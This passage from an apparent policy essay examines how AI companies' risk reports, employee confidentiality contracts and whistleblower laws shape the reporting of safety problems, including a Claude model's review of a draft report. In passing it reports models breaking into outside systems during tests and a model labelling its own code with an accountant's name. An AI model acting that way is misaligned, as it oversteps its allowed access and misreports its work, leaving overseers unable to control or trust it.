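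Anthropic counts on these readers to object if the redactions would stop an outside safety researcher from judging the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can then declare the report "significantly redacted". If a report declared significantly redacted covers a model that has crossed the RSP's threshold for automated research, Anthropic must get an outside review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but not the confidential text.

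Readers cannot catch a problem that nobody has noticed. The February 2026 risk report was wrong about the bioweapon filters because Anthropic, as it later admitted, had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. An employee could have read all the redacted text without learning that the filters were off. The same was true of the models that broke into outside systems during tests. Casar later asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

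Employees may also miss something that the report leaves out. Mowshowitz thought well of the August report, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst. Much of the relevant evidence is not in the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five removed passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Few employees would have the time or the standing to ask that many.

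The choice of readers matters too, but the RSP sets a minimum number without a method for choosing them. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and three of them know a claim is false. If it picks 200 readers at random, the chance that at least one of the three is among them is 14%. If it picks people who work on the systems the report describes, the chance is much better.

Anthropic tried a broader check in August, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have published an abstract version. It also revealed that senior people had disagreed about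 whether to raise the risk rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it kept the incident secret. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in judging a report about Claude models, as the review acknowledged. Still, comparing a report with the company's wider records can reveal omissions that aren't apparent from the report alone. Human reviewers could make the same comparison if Anthropic gave them similar access and more than 24 minutes to do the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026, but had not done so by August.

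### Contracts that buy silence

A finding is harder to bury when the employee who made it can speak publicly after leaving, because managers can't count on it staying inside the company. Until 2024, OpenAI made speaking out harder for departing staff, who had to sign non-disparagement agreements to be sure of keeping their equity.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, press coverage led OpenAI to back down. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

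A second dispute followed in July, when insiders said that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone bound by a non-disparagement clause must also be free to disclose that it exists, so that outsiders can object to it. But these promises don't cancel a duty of confidentiality, so a former employee who is free to call a launch reckless may still be unable to show anyone the session that proves it.

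A promise in a company policy may also be unenforceable. AIWI warns that most US technology companies employ people "at will", meaning the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that this usually overrides internal policies on retaliation.

### Where the law protects employees, and where it doesn't

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode showed the danger of self-policing. Later that month, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to protect whistleblowers and keep one of its models paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter created no legal duty, so OpenAI was free to refuse.

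The federal Dodd-Frank Act gives employees a reason to avoid internal channels. It protects whistleblowers who report violations of securities law, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who tells only the company, as most companies ask, isn't covered.

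The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly closes this gap by protecting employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud internally. Neither law was written for strange behaviour by an AI model. They could help an employee who believed the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but probably not one who had only seen the model misbehave.

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, is more useful. It covers reports made inside a company as well as to the government, and forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent whistleblowing (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). But the report must concern a violation of the law, and it is probably not illegal for a model to put an accountant's name on its own code. SB 53 adds some protection for reports of catastrophic danger, but late amendments narrowed who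 qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

Bullock and Arnold prefer to protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase from the law covering federal employees. They argue against basing protection on whether the company has breached its own safety policy. Each safety promise would then give employees another ground for a protected complaint, so the law would discourage companies from making promises.

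The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard to AI companies and add national security to the list of dangers. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. By late August, neither had become law. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

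The Act would protect reports made inside the company or to the government, and would stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues give OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as an example. Current law might not have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, because the warning might not have described a crime. The same paper says that New York is the only state whose law protects more than reports of illegal conduct, but Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois statute that also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers.

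Sayidali and colleagues favour the Act but think it leaves important gaps. Koch also leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws. Even a good law would give an employee a remedy only after retaliation, and the employee would still have to show that the report caused it. A minor finding, such as one piece of mislabelled code, would probably not meet the standard.

### What companies say against these safeguards

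Companies reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, since a rival could learn a great deal from one detailed report about an unreleased model. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disputed reason for dismissing the three researchers was that they had mishandled sensitive information. But secrecy is a weak argument against an internal appeal, because nothing leaves the company when an employee writes to its directors. For reports to the government, Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure hotline that would protect business information and make leaks to competitors less likely.

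Executives also fear that strong protections would make their companies unmanageable. An employee who expects to be fired could file a safety report to make the firing look like retaliation, or someone could use a blocking rule to sabotage a rival team's launch. Motive matters less for a finding than for a concern, because engineers can rerun a session whatever the reporter's motive. An accusation against a manager is harder to check. The company can punish only reports that the employee knew were false, and have someone other than the accused manager decide what the employee knew. It should also let employees ask questions before they accuse anyone. In 2026, Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally about possible RSP violations, according to a policy page it still updates (Anthropic, 2023).

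The objection about false alarms is the strongest, because most findings that delay a launch will turn out to be minor. With the figures in the example, a two-week delay is worth its cost to the company only if more than 4% of such findings are serious. A two-day delay would cost about $290,000, so it would be worthwhile if at least one in 175 were serious, provided two days are enough to tell which findings need more time. A company could therefore let any credible finding stop a launch for two days, and require confirmation from triage before extending the delay.

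Checking ten findings one after another would still delay a launch by 20 days, so the company would need enough engineers to check them at the same time. It would also have to start the model's trial early enough that most findings arrive before the final week before launch. A manager with three weeks left can often fix a flaw without moving the launch date, and then has much less reason to hide it.
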